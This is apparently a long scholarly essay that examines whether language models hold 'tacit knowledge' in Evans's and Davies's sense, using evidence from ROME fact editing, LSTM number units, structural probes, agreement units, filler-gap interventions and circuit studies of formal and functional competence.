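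Causal systematicity is the main requirement for tacit knowledge. If the toy network had memorized each prompt separately, it would answer just as well but would have no common factor, and so no tacit knowledge. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the network. Changing a common factor should change the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorized pair should change only one answer. This is a version of Evans's test of loss in which researchers cause the loss deliberately.

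A process is systematic only relative to some pattern. The toy network might have one mechanism for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another for every prompt about the Sacré-Cœur, but no single mechanism for all prompts whose answer is "Paris". A claim that a component holds tacit knowledge must therefore specify the pattern. A common factor could be a single neuron, a layer or a scattered set of neurons. Davies requires the inputs and outputs to represent something, but not the common factor, so a component could be a common factor and still fail Harding's tests for representation.

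### Why Davies excluded distributed networks

Davies thought that most neural networks of interest would fail. In an ordinary computer program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. In a network with distributed representations, each input is a pattern of activity over many units, and the part that corresponds to coffee changes with context, so it is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to every input about coffee, the inputs don't meet the constraint of syntactic structure. Nothing then guarantees that they engage the same mechanism, so Davies concluded that such networks lack causal systematicity as well.

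*Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) gives one reason to doubt this conclusion, which is that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. This is odd because a look-up table has outputs only for the inputs it lists, while networks often respond sensibly to inputs they have never received. The article proposes to repair the criterion by revising causal systematicity, so that several dispositions can share one underlying basis. It also suggests that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having any effects of its own, which would break the link between tacit knowledge and causes that Evans and Davies both relied on.

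Budding keeps the requirement of causal systematicity but weakens that of syntactic structure. On the weaker version, the network only has to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space and process them in the same way because they are close together. The inputs need not share an identical property. Budding argues that transformers meet this condition because of their embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the embedding layer sorts inputs roughly by meaning before the rest of the network processes them.

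### Is closeness enough?

Budding may concede too much in one respect. A transformer looks up the same initial vector for "coffee" in both of Davies's phrases, though some models add another vector for the word's position. Context affects the word's representation only later, when attention brings in information from other words. Prompts that name the Eiffel Tower therefore share an exact property at the input, and Davies's original constraint seems to hold for them. The weaker version is needed for prompts that refer to the tower in other words, such as "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars".

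But two prompts can share a name and concern different facts. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was completed in" begin with the same words and need different answers, so the shared property identifies a subject and not a fact about it.

Closeness has a similar weakness. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "Paris" and "Berlin" should be close together, and so should "hot" and "cold". "The capital of France is" may well be closer to "The capital of Germany is" than to "The French government sits in the city of", although the two prompts about France have the same answer. A network therefore has to separate some close inputs and bring together some distant ones. Later layers can do both, and if they do, they provide the syntactic structure and closeness in the embedding layer is only a starting point.

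Closeness does not guarantee a common mechanism either. A program could store a thousand prompts with their answers and give any new prompt the answer to the closest stored one. It would handle many paraphrases correctly. If ten of its entries gave the location of the Eiffel Tower, each worded differently, each entry would cover only the wordings nearest to it, and no single component would cover them all. If a researcher changed the answer in one entry to "Rome", the program would answer "Rome" to a cluster of similar prompts and "Paris" to the rest. Someone who tried only close paraphrases would mistake that one entry for the common factor for the fact. Researchers can guard against this mistake by testing paraphrases that differ from one another as much as possible.

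Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take the same path through a model, and relies on editing experiments for indirect evidence that they do.

### ROME as evidence of a common factor

The main evidence is Meng and colleagues' work with ROME, which rewrites one MLP layer so that a model gives a new answer about a chosen subject. If the layer contains a common factor for the location of the Eiffel Tower, an edit there should change every answer that depends on the location and no others. The edits had roughly this effect. They carried over to nearly all rephrased prompts and mostly left answers about other subjects unchanged. Budding concludes that the MLP layer works as a kind of causal common factor, and that at least some language models probably have tacit knowledge. The conclusion comes with reservations, because the success rates fall short of 100%, one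 neuron can take part in several unrelated processes, and a common factor may extend over several layers.

An edit can also create a common factor where there was none. ROME ties the new answer to the subject's name, so any later prompt that contains the name, however it is worded, will tend to produce the new answer. This would happen even if the unedited model had ten separate routes from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", so consistent answers after the edit don't show that the original answers had a common source.

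Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at almost any layer. This weakens the tacit-knowledge account less than it weakens the claim that one layer stores the fact, because a common factor only has to mediate between inputs and outputs, and several layers can do so in succession. But the finding fits equally well with the idea that researchers can install a new common factor at almost any layer.

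Switching a component off avoids this problem because it adds no new answer. The closest match to Evans's test is the "Obama neuron" that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing it impaired the model's recall of facts about Obama but not about Trump, much as a speaker who loses the name "Ann" loses ten sentences and keeps the other ninety. Unless the result is an artifact of how strongly the neuron was suppressed, it supports a common factor for a name, but not for any particular fact about the person, such as where Obama was born.

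### Which pattern do the edits support?

A common factor for the whole fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital would cover statements in both directions, from country to city and from city to country. ROME's edits mostly failed to carry over to reversed statements, but this may be partly due to the editing method and the test itself. The reversal curse is more informative because it appeared without editing, in models that had learned each fact in only one order. In Evans's terms, this is a test of learning, and the result suggests that no single state in these models covered both directions.

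The failure on reversed statements limits what a model could tacitly know, but does not rule out tacit knowledge altogether. A rule such as "given a country and a request for its capital, produce the capital" is still a rule even though it works in only one direction. A component that mediated this rule across dozens of different wordings would be a causal common factor in Davies's sense.

Synonyms are more of a problem because they concern the difference between meanings and words. A common factor for a person's profession should affect both "linguistics" and "linguist". Something that only made the word "linguistics" more likely would be what Niu and colleagues call a token expression pattern. ROME's edits carried over to synonyms only about half the time, which puts them somewhere between the two.

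Davies's account doesn't specify how far a pattern must extend before it counts as knowledge in the ordinary sense. But it does make part of the dispute measurable. Researchers can test which inputs a neuron mediates and where its influence stops, instead of asking whether it holds a pattern or knowledge.

BERT's plural neuron, for example, influences a range of plural words, so it is a plausible common factor in choosing such words before a noun. But BERT still usually chose the right determiner without it, so other components must also mediate these choices, and the neuron is at best one part of a common factor.

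### Is it knowledge?

Budding notes that the term "tacit knowledge" is controversial and keeps it mainly because earlier writers used it. The paper is about what causes a model's behaviour, not whether that cause should be called knowledge. The dispute over the term was first about human speakers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Davies himself listed three ways in which tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge: people aren't conscious of it, they have only a tacit grasp of the concepts involved, and they can't combine it freely with other things they know.

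The best argument for calling tacit knowledge a kind of knowledge starts from people's ability to understand sentences they have never heard. They seem to derive a new sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words, much as they would derive a conclusion from premises they believe. But Evans's word learner can also work out what new sentences mean, using twenty dispositions that need not be beliefs.

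The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested a different test. People who hear an accurate statement of a rule they have long followed often recognize it as right "from the inside", like a patient in psychoanalysis who acknowledges a repressed motive. Nagel took such recognition as a good reason to speak of knowledge. Stephen Stich doubted that speakers could recognize most grammatical rules in this way, because the rules are so technical, and in *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971) he denied that speakers know that their grammar is such and such. The test can't apply to a neuron, which doesn't recognize anything. A whole model might endorse a correct statement of a rule, but it could do so because its training text included grammar books.

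Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" in other senses. Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, uses it for a state that carries information without being a genuine attitude such as belief, and reserves "implicit knowledge" for genuine attitudes that a person can't put into words. Davies's common factors could be tacit knowledge in roughly Weiss's sense, although Davies doesn't require them to carry information. Thornton (2022), in *Tacit knowledge*, understands it as practical knowledge tied to particular situations and structured by concepts. A skilled carpenter might have that kind of knowledge, but it is hard to see how an MLP layer could.

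Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language falls short of belief, because a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She might refuse to eat it, warn her friends, serve it to her enemies, or take a spoonful a day to build up immunity. A rat that has learned to avoid the soup uses what it learned only to avoid it, so it doesn't have the belief. A speaker's tacit knowledge of grammar is like the rat's state, since the speaker uses it only to produce and understand sentences.

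Some factual states in language models meet this standard better than human knowledge of grammar does. Budding recounts that after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edited state therefore served more than one purpose, affecting a description of a walk as well as answers about the tower's location. But the rest of the model had to supply the route and its sights, so Evans's condition supports attributing belief to the whole model, if to anything, and not to the edited layer. The plural neuron is closer to the rat, because its known effects are confined to words that come before a noun.

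Even if such a state were a belief, it would not have to be knowledge, because knowledge must be true and Davies's constraints don't mention truth. The evidence from ROME consists of edits that insert falsehoods. If the edits work as Budding describes, a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome has the same kind of causal common factor as one that places it in Paris. Both would meet Davies's constraints, yet nobody can know, tacitly or otherwise, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Chomsky's case hardly raises this problem, because the rules that guide a person's speech largely determine what is correct in that person's version of the language, whereas nothing inside a model determines where the Eiffel Tower is. For facts, "tacit rule" would be a safer term than "tacit knowledge", since a rule can guide a system and still be wrong.

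## What "syntax" can mean inside a model

Grammar should be the easiest place to find tacit rules in a language model, because current models rarely make grammatical mistakes. Syntax is the part of grammar that governs how words combine into phrases and sentences. (Davies's "syntactic structure" is a different notion, which concerns physical properties of inputs.) But researchers who say that a model or a component has syntax can mean at least four things. In "The boys near the car greet the guy", for example, the verb has to agree with "boys" and not with the nearer noun "car". A claim about syntax here could be any of these:

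- **The model prefers grammatical sentences.** It gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". The evidence comes from minimal pairs, preferably ones that statistics on short word sequences can't solve.
- **A probe can decode grammatical structure from the model's activations.** For example, it can identify "boys" as the subject of "greet". The probe has to succeed on new sentences and do much worse on a control task.
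- **Certain units matter for a construction.** When researchers switch them off, the model starts to choose "greets". The damage has to be greater than with comparable units, and other abilities have to survive.
- **A mechanism applies a rule to abstract structure, whatever the words.** It finds the subject and matches the verb to it, even if the nouns are new to the model. The evidence has to include unfamiliar or unlikely words, and interventions that change the output as the rule predicts.

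One of these claims can be true of a model when the next is not. The 5-gram model that scored 70% on determiners in BLiMP gives many grammatical sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical counterparts, but it has no mechanism for structure. A probe can decode a structure that the model never uses, and a unit can affect agreement only because it responds to words ending in "s". Linguists who speak of a rule of syntax usually mean something like the last claim, which is the hardest to establish.

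One way to test whether a probe detects syntax is to remove the meanings of the words. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) replaces words in real sentences with invented words of the same part of speech and calls the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The invented words have no meaning and no history of occurring together, so a probe that succeeds on these sentences must rely on other clues, such as word order and the remaining real words.

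Another way to test for a rule is to make it apply where it shouldn't. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris) gives an example from Turkish pronunciation, where "n" becomes "ŋ" before "g", so *sen* + *ge* becomes *seŋge*. If a model has a feature that encodes this rule, switching the feature off should make the model produce *senge*, and forcing it on should make the model produce the wrong form *seŋde* from *sen* + *de*. We wouldn't expect that particular mistake from a model that had only memorized correct forms.

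### Number and syntax units in an LSTM

The best-known "syntax unit" is one that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found in an LSTM, a type of network that was common in language modelling before the transformer. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. At each word, a cell's value C changes according to

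Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ,

where C̃ is a candidate for the new value and the "gates" f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its old value whatever the next word is. A cell could therefore store the number of the subject and hold it in this way until the verb arrives.

Lakretz and colleagues switched off each of the network's 1,300 units in turn and tested whether it still chose the right verb form. Two units stood out, one for plural subjects and one for singular subjects:

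| Sentence | All units on | Plural unit off | Singular unit off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10 points |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. When no other noun came between subject and verb, switching off a single unit made much less difference, and often hardly any. The network also had at least ten short-range units that stored the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it was the subject. So the network had both a shallow heuristic and a mechanism that could ignore "car". Even when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units almost always stored the right number. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units sometimes outweighed them.

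To find out what controls the long-range units, they trained a linear model to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's structure, and examined the units it relied on most. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rose between the main subject and its verb and dropped right after the verb, even when a clause with its own verb came in between. Unit 1150 had exceptionally strong connections to the two number units. While it is active, these connections push f towards 1 and i towards 0, which could be how the number units hold their values past "car".

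This evidence shows that some units matter for a construction and includes a plausible account of how they work together. But the synthetic sentences used only 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 10 for locations (such as "car") and 15 verbs, none of them invented. The causal evidence for unit 1150 is also indirect. Switching off the whole group of syntax units hurt accuracy on most sentences with an intervening noun. When units were switched off one at a time, however, only the two number units consistently reduced accuracy on such sentences to about chance, so unit 1150 is probably not indispensable. "Subject-to-verb unit" would describe it more accurately than "syntax unit".

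### Reading parse trees from word vectors

A probe can look for the structure of a whole sentence and not just for one construction. Linguists often draw this structure as a parse tree, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was" and "store" is four links away, although "store" stands right next to "was". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that turns the distances between a model's word vectors into distances in the tree:

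‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j.

Squaring the distances matters. Suppose three words form a chain, a–b–c, so that a and c are two links apart. If their transformed vectors are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), the squared distances are 1 from a to b, 1 from b to c, and 2 from a to c, which match the number of links. Without squaring, the distance from a to c would be about 1.41. Squared distances can fit any tree in this way if every link is at right angles to all the others.

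Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for BERT and the earlier model ELMo, but not for simpler baselines. Oliver's Notes, a personal website, gives a best result of 82.5% of links recovered for the larger BERT. Since the same matrix has to work for every sentence, it can't simply memorize trees. In Hewitt's informal test in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, subject and verb stayed close together even when the verb had the wrong form, so the probe was probably not just pairing words with the same grammatical number.

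All of this supports the claim that a probe can decode structure. Whether BERT uses the tree to predict words is a further question.

### Does syntax have its own layers?

In the same year, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, argued that BERT handles syntax in earlier layers than meaning. Older language software had often worked in stages, first identifying parts of speech, then phrases, then who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight such tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT, giving the probes one more layer at a time. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, their "expected layer" for a task is

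Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first classified "Toronto" as a city. They reclassified it as an organization (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing someone "smoked". Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory.

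Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, objected that a task can have a high expected layer because its improvement is spread over many layers, not because it comes late. If all the improvement comes at layer 2, the expected layer is 2, but if each of the 24 layers adds the same amount, it is 12.5. Improvement was more spread out for the tasks about meaning. The largest single improvement came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. The results therefore fit equally well with a model that processes syntax and meaning in parallel through all its layers.

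Niu, Lu and Penn also re-examined a study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had located surface features such as sentence length in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Probes for the study's three syntactic tasks and four of its five semantic tasks all did best at layers 6 to 9, and only the surface tasks were clearly separate. The layers that Niu, Lu and Penn's own new probe relied on varied with the sentence and with the random numbers used to start its training.

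Researchers also disagree about which tasks test syntax. In Jawahar and colleagues' benchmark, deciding whether the subject is singular or plural counts as a semantic task. A reviewer questioned this, and Niu, Lu and Penn agreed that number and tense are arguably matters of syntax. Lakretz and colleagues had used subject number as their main example of syntax. Researchers can't say which layers handle syntax until they agree on which tasks are syntactic.

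### Units for 67 grammatical contrasts

In December 2025, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues published a much broader search, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They searched seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters each, for the units that respond to each of the 67 contrasts in BLiMP. A unit here is one entry of the residual stream after one layer, so GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 1,600 entries each, has 76,800 units.

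For each contrast, they recorded every unit's activation at the last token of the 1,000 grammatical and 1,000 ungrammatical sentences. They ignored plus and minus signs and calculated

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average activations for the two groups, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n the number of sentences in each group. They then kept the 1% of units with the highest t, which is 768 units in GPT-2 XL. The method borrows from brain research, where scientists find regions that respond to faces by comparing activity for faces and for other objects.

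The selection rule returns 1% of the units even if none of them is related to grammar, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues had to show that the selection was stable. They split the sentence pairs for each contrast into two halves and searched each half separately. Averaged over the models, the overlap between the two sets of units ranged from 63% to 95%, depending on the contrast, compared with 1% by chance. The overlap was also 1% when they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical".

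That control shows the method doesn't just return units that are always unusually active. It can't show that the units respond to grammar, because the fake pairs contain no consistent difference, while real pairs may contain several. For instance, ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable than grammatical ones, so a unit that responded to any unlikely word would also turn up in both halves.

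Next they switched off the units they had found with one half of the pairs and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. In the appendices they varied the number of units and the method:

| Intervention | Drop with selected units | Drop with random units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.3 points | 1.0 points |
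| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.2 points | 12.7 points |
| Set 1% of units to an average activation | 7.9 points | 5.8 points |

The effect also varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of 3.9 in the other five and by 0.8 in DeepSeek. The last row of the table is probably less damaging to the study than it looks. The researchers replaced every selected activation with one average, which was almost zero in five of the models, so in those models the result should be almost the same as setting the units to zero. The large drop with random units probably comes mostly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

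So the selected units affect the choice between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, at least in some models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not report whether switching off the units for one contrast left performance on the others intact, or whether the models could still do other tasks normally. Without those results, the experiment only partly supports the claim that particular units matter for a particular construction.

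They compared which units the search selected for different contrasts. Contrasts in the same BLiMP category shared more units on average than contrasts in different categories, mainly because of the agreement categories. Contrasts within determiner–noun agreement shared 69% of their units, those within subject–verb agreement 40%, and those within anaphor agreement (words like "himself") 23%. In some other categories, such as quantifiers and irregular forms, the contrasts shared very few units, although the search found a consistent set for each contrast.

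No unit in any model was selected for all 67 contrasts, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues take as evidence against general-purpose syntax units. That standard is very strict, since it excludes a unit in Gemma that was selected for 52 of the 67. It would be useful to know what that unit responds to. The selected units also didn't form a "syntax layer". Those for verb and determiner agreement were mostly in the final layers, those for several other phenomena were in the first layers, and few were in the middle, where Jawahar and colleagues had placed syntax.

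### How syntactic are the agreement units?

Different types of agreement also shared units with one another, which suggests that agreement is a real category inside these models and not just in textbooks. To check whether the shared units respond to grammar or to meaning, Kryvosheieva and colleagues built a lexical control. They took grammatical sentences from BLiMP and replaced a noun or a verb with another of similar length and frequency, then reviewed the results by hand to make sure that only the meaning had changed. They searched for the units that best separated the original sentences from the altered ones, and compared them with the agreement units:

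| Agreement units compared with units for… | Shared units |
| --- | --- |
| Other types of agreement | 15.3–23.2% |
| A changed noun or verb | 13.3% |
| Other grammatical phenomena | 5.7–8.2% |

They conclude that the agreement units "primarily capture syntactic, not semantic, distinctions", because 13.3% is lower than the figures for other types of agreement. But it is only two points below the lowest of those figures, and five points above the highest figure for other grammatical phenomena. If these units were specialized for syntax, one would expect them to have more in common with the units for other grammatical contrasts than with units that detect a change of word, but they have less.

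There are at least two possible explanations. Agreement errors and the altered sentences both involve nouns and verbs, so the shared units may process those kinds of words in general. Or the shared units may respond to any word that is unlikely in its context, whether because of grammar or meaning. BERT's plural neuron raised a similar question because it also affected "scattered", which is grammatical with both singular and plural nouns. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the lexical control pools sentences from all 67 contrasts, including the agreement ones, while each of the other figures comes from comparing contrasts that have their own sentence templates.

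The results show only that these units respond consistently to agreement errors, and that different types of agreement share more units with each other than with other phenomena. Calling the units "primarily syntactic" would require a comparison in which the grammatical sentences are as improbable as the ungrammatical ones. For example, "Sam ate these glaciers" is unlikely but grammatical, while "Sam ate these apple" is ungrammatical. A unit that responded only to the second would be a much better candidate for a syntactic unit.

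Some of the evidence from other languages favours the original reading. In Gemma, English and Russian agreement shared about 10% of their units. The two languages use different alphabets, so the overlap is hard to explain by shared spellings. The figure for English and Chinese was only 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with similar syntax shared more units for subject–verb agreement. That result is harder to interpret, because closely related languages such as Czech and Serbo-Croatian, which shared 72%, also have many similar words and endings.

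### Moving a gap from one construction to another

A rule over abstract structure should apply to sentences that look different but share that structure. In "I wonder what the lion ate", the object of "ate" comes before the verb and leaves a gap after it. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" has the same kind of gap. Linguists call the phrase that belongs in the gap, here "the gazelle", the filler. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether models use the same mechanism for seven constructions of this type.

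They started from pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". Let s be the model's internal vector for the sentence with a gap, b the vector for the one without, and a a direction of length one. The intervention replaces b with

b + (s · a − b · a) a,

which swaps in the other sentence's value along a and leaves everything else alone. With a = (1, 0), b = (2, 5) and s = (−3, 7), the result is (−3, 5). The researchers trained a so that the swap made the model expect a full stop in place of "him". They then applied the same direction to constructions that had not been part of the training.

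The direction usually carried over to other filler–gap constructions. In three models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, it had clearly larger effects on those constructions than on two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement, where the two words are about as far apart as a filler and its gap, but there is no gap. The other used ordinary verbs with and without objects, and required the same choice between a full stop and "him". A direction that merely made full stops more likely should have worked on this second control too.

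Interventions on a trained direction can mislead by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. That is less of a worry in this experiment, because such a pathway would have to work for constructions outside the training data and fail for both controls. Of the experiments discussed, this one comes closest to showing a mechanism that applies to abstract structure.

Two results count against a fully abstract rule. First, the intervention worked better when both fillers were people or both were things ("who" or "what"), even within a single construction, although the usual grammatical rule makes no such distinction. Second, a direction trained on sentences with one clause transferred poorly to sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said the man liked". Its effect fell sharply at "said" and recovered only towards the second verb. Since speakers can stretch these constructions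 over several clauses, a general rule should work for both lengths. But this test would not detect the same rule if the model stored the filler along a different direction until the second clause began.

A construction's frequency also seemed to matter. Mechanisms for frequent constructions tended to carry over to rare ones that resembled them, and Boguraev and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of a rare construction for a model to develop a separate mechanism for it. They acknowledge that imperfect transfer could mean that models apply a rule noisily. But they point out that the rules may be fuzzy in people too, and that nobody has settled how systematic behaviour must be to count as following a rule.

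This study's result is compatible with the doubts Kryvosheieva and colleagues raise about general syntax units, although they contrast the two. A direction can spread thinly over hundreds of entries of the residual stream, so a search for the 1% of entries with the strongest individual response could easily miss it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

### Formal and functional competence

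A part of a model should be called "syntax" only if it differs from the parts that handle facts or reasoning. In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues made this testable by distinguishing formal from functional competence. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including word forms, sentence structure and relations between word meanings. Functional competence is the ability to use language to achieve things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, and a sense of the situation and of other people. For example, choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" is formal, while completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is functional.

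The distinction comes from research on the brain, where a network of regions responds to sentences but not to mathematics or computer code. Some neuroscientists dispute that the separation is so clean. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might do better at functional tasks if they had a similar division, and that training might produce one by itself.

One way to look for it is to copy the brain experiments. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units that responded most differently to sentences and to lists of non-words, and found that switching these off harmed a model's language more than switching off other units did. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, doubt that this reveals a language network. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. A search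 for large differences is likely to select these neurons, and disturbing them even slightly can ruin a model's performance in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who adapted AlKhamissi's method, ran a control with fake labels. This makes it less likely that they just selected such neurons, but it doesn't rule out that switching units off caused general damage.

Hanna and colleagues instead compared circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that is enough to perform a task. To test one, they run the model on a normal prompt but replace everything that flows through the other connections with activations from a prompt that calls for a different answer. With m as the normal model's score, m₀ its score on the other prompt and m_C the score with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is

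F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀).

In their illustration, the model has to continue "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two" with "trults". The scores are 3.51 for the normal model, −2.41 for the other prompt and 3.29 for the circuit, so the circuit's faithfulness is F = 5.70 / 5.92 ≈ 0.96. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The average circuit for subject–verb agreement contained only 0.71% of a model's connections.

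They then measured how many connections two circuits share, as a fraction of all the connections in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task. Formal tasks therefore overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks, which counts against a single region for grammar. By comparison, the circuit for naming a country's capital and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43.

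The pattern changed when Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between formal and functional tasks. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks together, and the grouping was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or individual neurons. They infer that formal tasks share a pool of mechanisms, and that several combinations of these mechanisms can perform the same task. The separation is modest, since a typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

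Every circuit, formal or functional, also included every MLP layer. Each MLP layer therefore seems to matter for both kinds of task, so showing that one matters for verbs or for capital cities is not enough to call it a grammar layer or a knowledge layer.

The division between formal and functional tasks is open to dispute. Hanna and colleagues followed Mahowald and colleagues in counting "Roses are a type of flower" as formal, because it concerns a relation between word meanings, but other researchers would call it knowledge about roses. Comparing circuits inside the models doesn't settle the question, because the task grouped with three functional tasks when judged by shared connections but with the formal tasks when judged by which circuits could perform it.

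## Grounding claims about components in well-defined tasks

Researchers who disagree about whether "Roses are a type of flower" tests language or knowledge can still agree on what a circuit does when a model completes that sentence. This suggests making a more modest claim about a component, limited to what it contributes to one task. The task has to be well defined, with a fixed set of inputs, a criterion for correct outputs, and contrasts that distinguish between rival descriptions of the component.

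Niu and colleagues similarly recommended testing model edits on grammar as well as on facts, because minimal pairs give researchers exact targets. For example, a task can use sentences with a gap before a noun, such as "Carl cures ___ horses", and compare "this" with "these". English grammar determines which is correct.

A fact such as Canada's capital has no one natural wrong answer to compare it with, because the possible false replacements are "seemingly endless" (Niu et al.). The choice of replacement matters because a neuron that makes a model prefer Ottawa to Rome may respond only to the mention of Canada, while one that makes it prefer Ottawa to Toronto may respond only to the word "capital".

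The difference is a matter of degree. Some factual questions have few possible answers, such as which day follows Tuesday. A researcher can also always limit a task's possible answers to Ottawa, Toronto and Rome, as long as they state that limit in their claim about the component.

### A worked example

Take the claim that BERT's plural neuron "knows the plural". Two more precise hypotheses could lie behind it:

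- **Number:** the neuron signals that the noun after the gap is plural, and the rest of the model uses the signal.
- **Frequency:** the neuron favours words that are common before plural nouns.

Both predict that "these" becomes less likely when researchers switch the neuron off, so "these" cannot decide between them. Other words can. Let p be a word's probability before plural nouns and s its probability before singular ones. If the number hypothesis is right, the model without the neuron is less sure that the noun is plural. Suppose it now gives a weight m to the possibility that the noun is singular. The word's probability before a plural noun should then change from p to

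(1 − m)p + ms.

If the model loses all its information about number, m is 0.5. For the frequency hypothesis, suppose that the neuron doubles the probability of every word that fills the gap at least 100 times in 10,000 before plural nouns, and leaves other words alone. All the numbers in this table are invented, and they give occurrences per 10,000 gaps:

| Word class | Example | Before plurals | Before singulars | Before plurals, neuron off (number) | Before plurals, neuron off (frequency) |
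| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural only, common | these | 400 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Plural only, rare | sundry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mostly plural | scattered | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Either, common | the | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Mostly singular | sole | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |

The result would favour the frequency hypothesis if "the" fell by half and "sundry" didn't change, and the number hypothesis if "sundry" fell by half, "the" didn't change and "sole" became more likely. The number hypothesis also applies if the neuron carries only part of the information. For example, if "these" fell to 320 instead of 200, m would be 0.2. We could then test that value on all the other words; "scattered" should fall to 8.2 and "sole" should rise to 2.8.

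The real neuron's effects count against this simple frequency hypothesis, because "scattered" became less likely while words that go equally well with singular and plural nouns mostly changed little. But the neuron might respond to any plural word nearby, whether or not the determiner belongs to it. The same words would then become more or less likely, so researchers have to vary the sentence to tell this hypothesis from the number hypothesis. In "Carl moved ___ box of apples", the determiner belongs to a singular noun, but a plural noun follows. In "Carl moved ___ boxes of fruit", the determiner belongs to a plural noun, and a singular noun follows. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that switching the neuron off cuts the odds of "these" against "this" to a sixth in the second sentence and leaves them unchanged in the first. That would favour the number hypothesis. If it cut the odds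 to a third in both, the neuron would seem to respond to any nearby plural.

If a neuron passed these tests, the results would support a claim such as "when a word is missing before a noun, this neuron carries part of BERT's information about whether that noun is plural". Other researchers could tell what would refute this claim, which is hard to do with the claim that the neuron "knows the plural".

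### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this approach from one neuron to a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the formal theory. The researcher proposes an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, and tests whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part.

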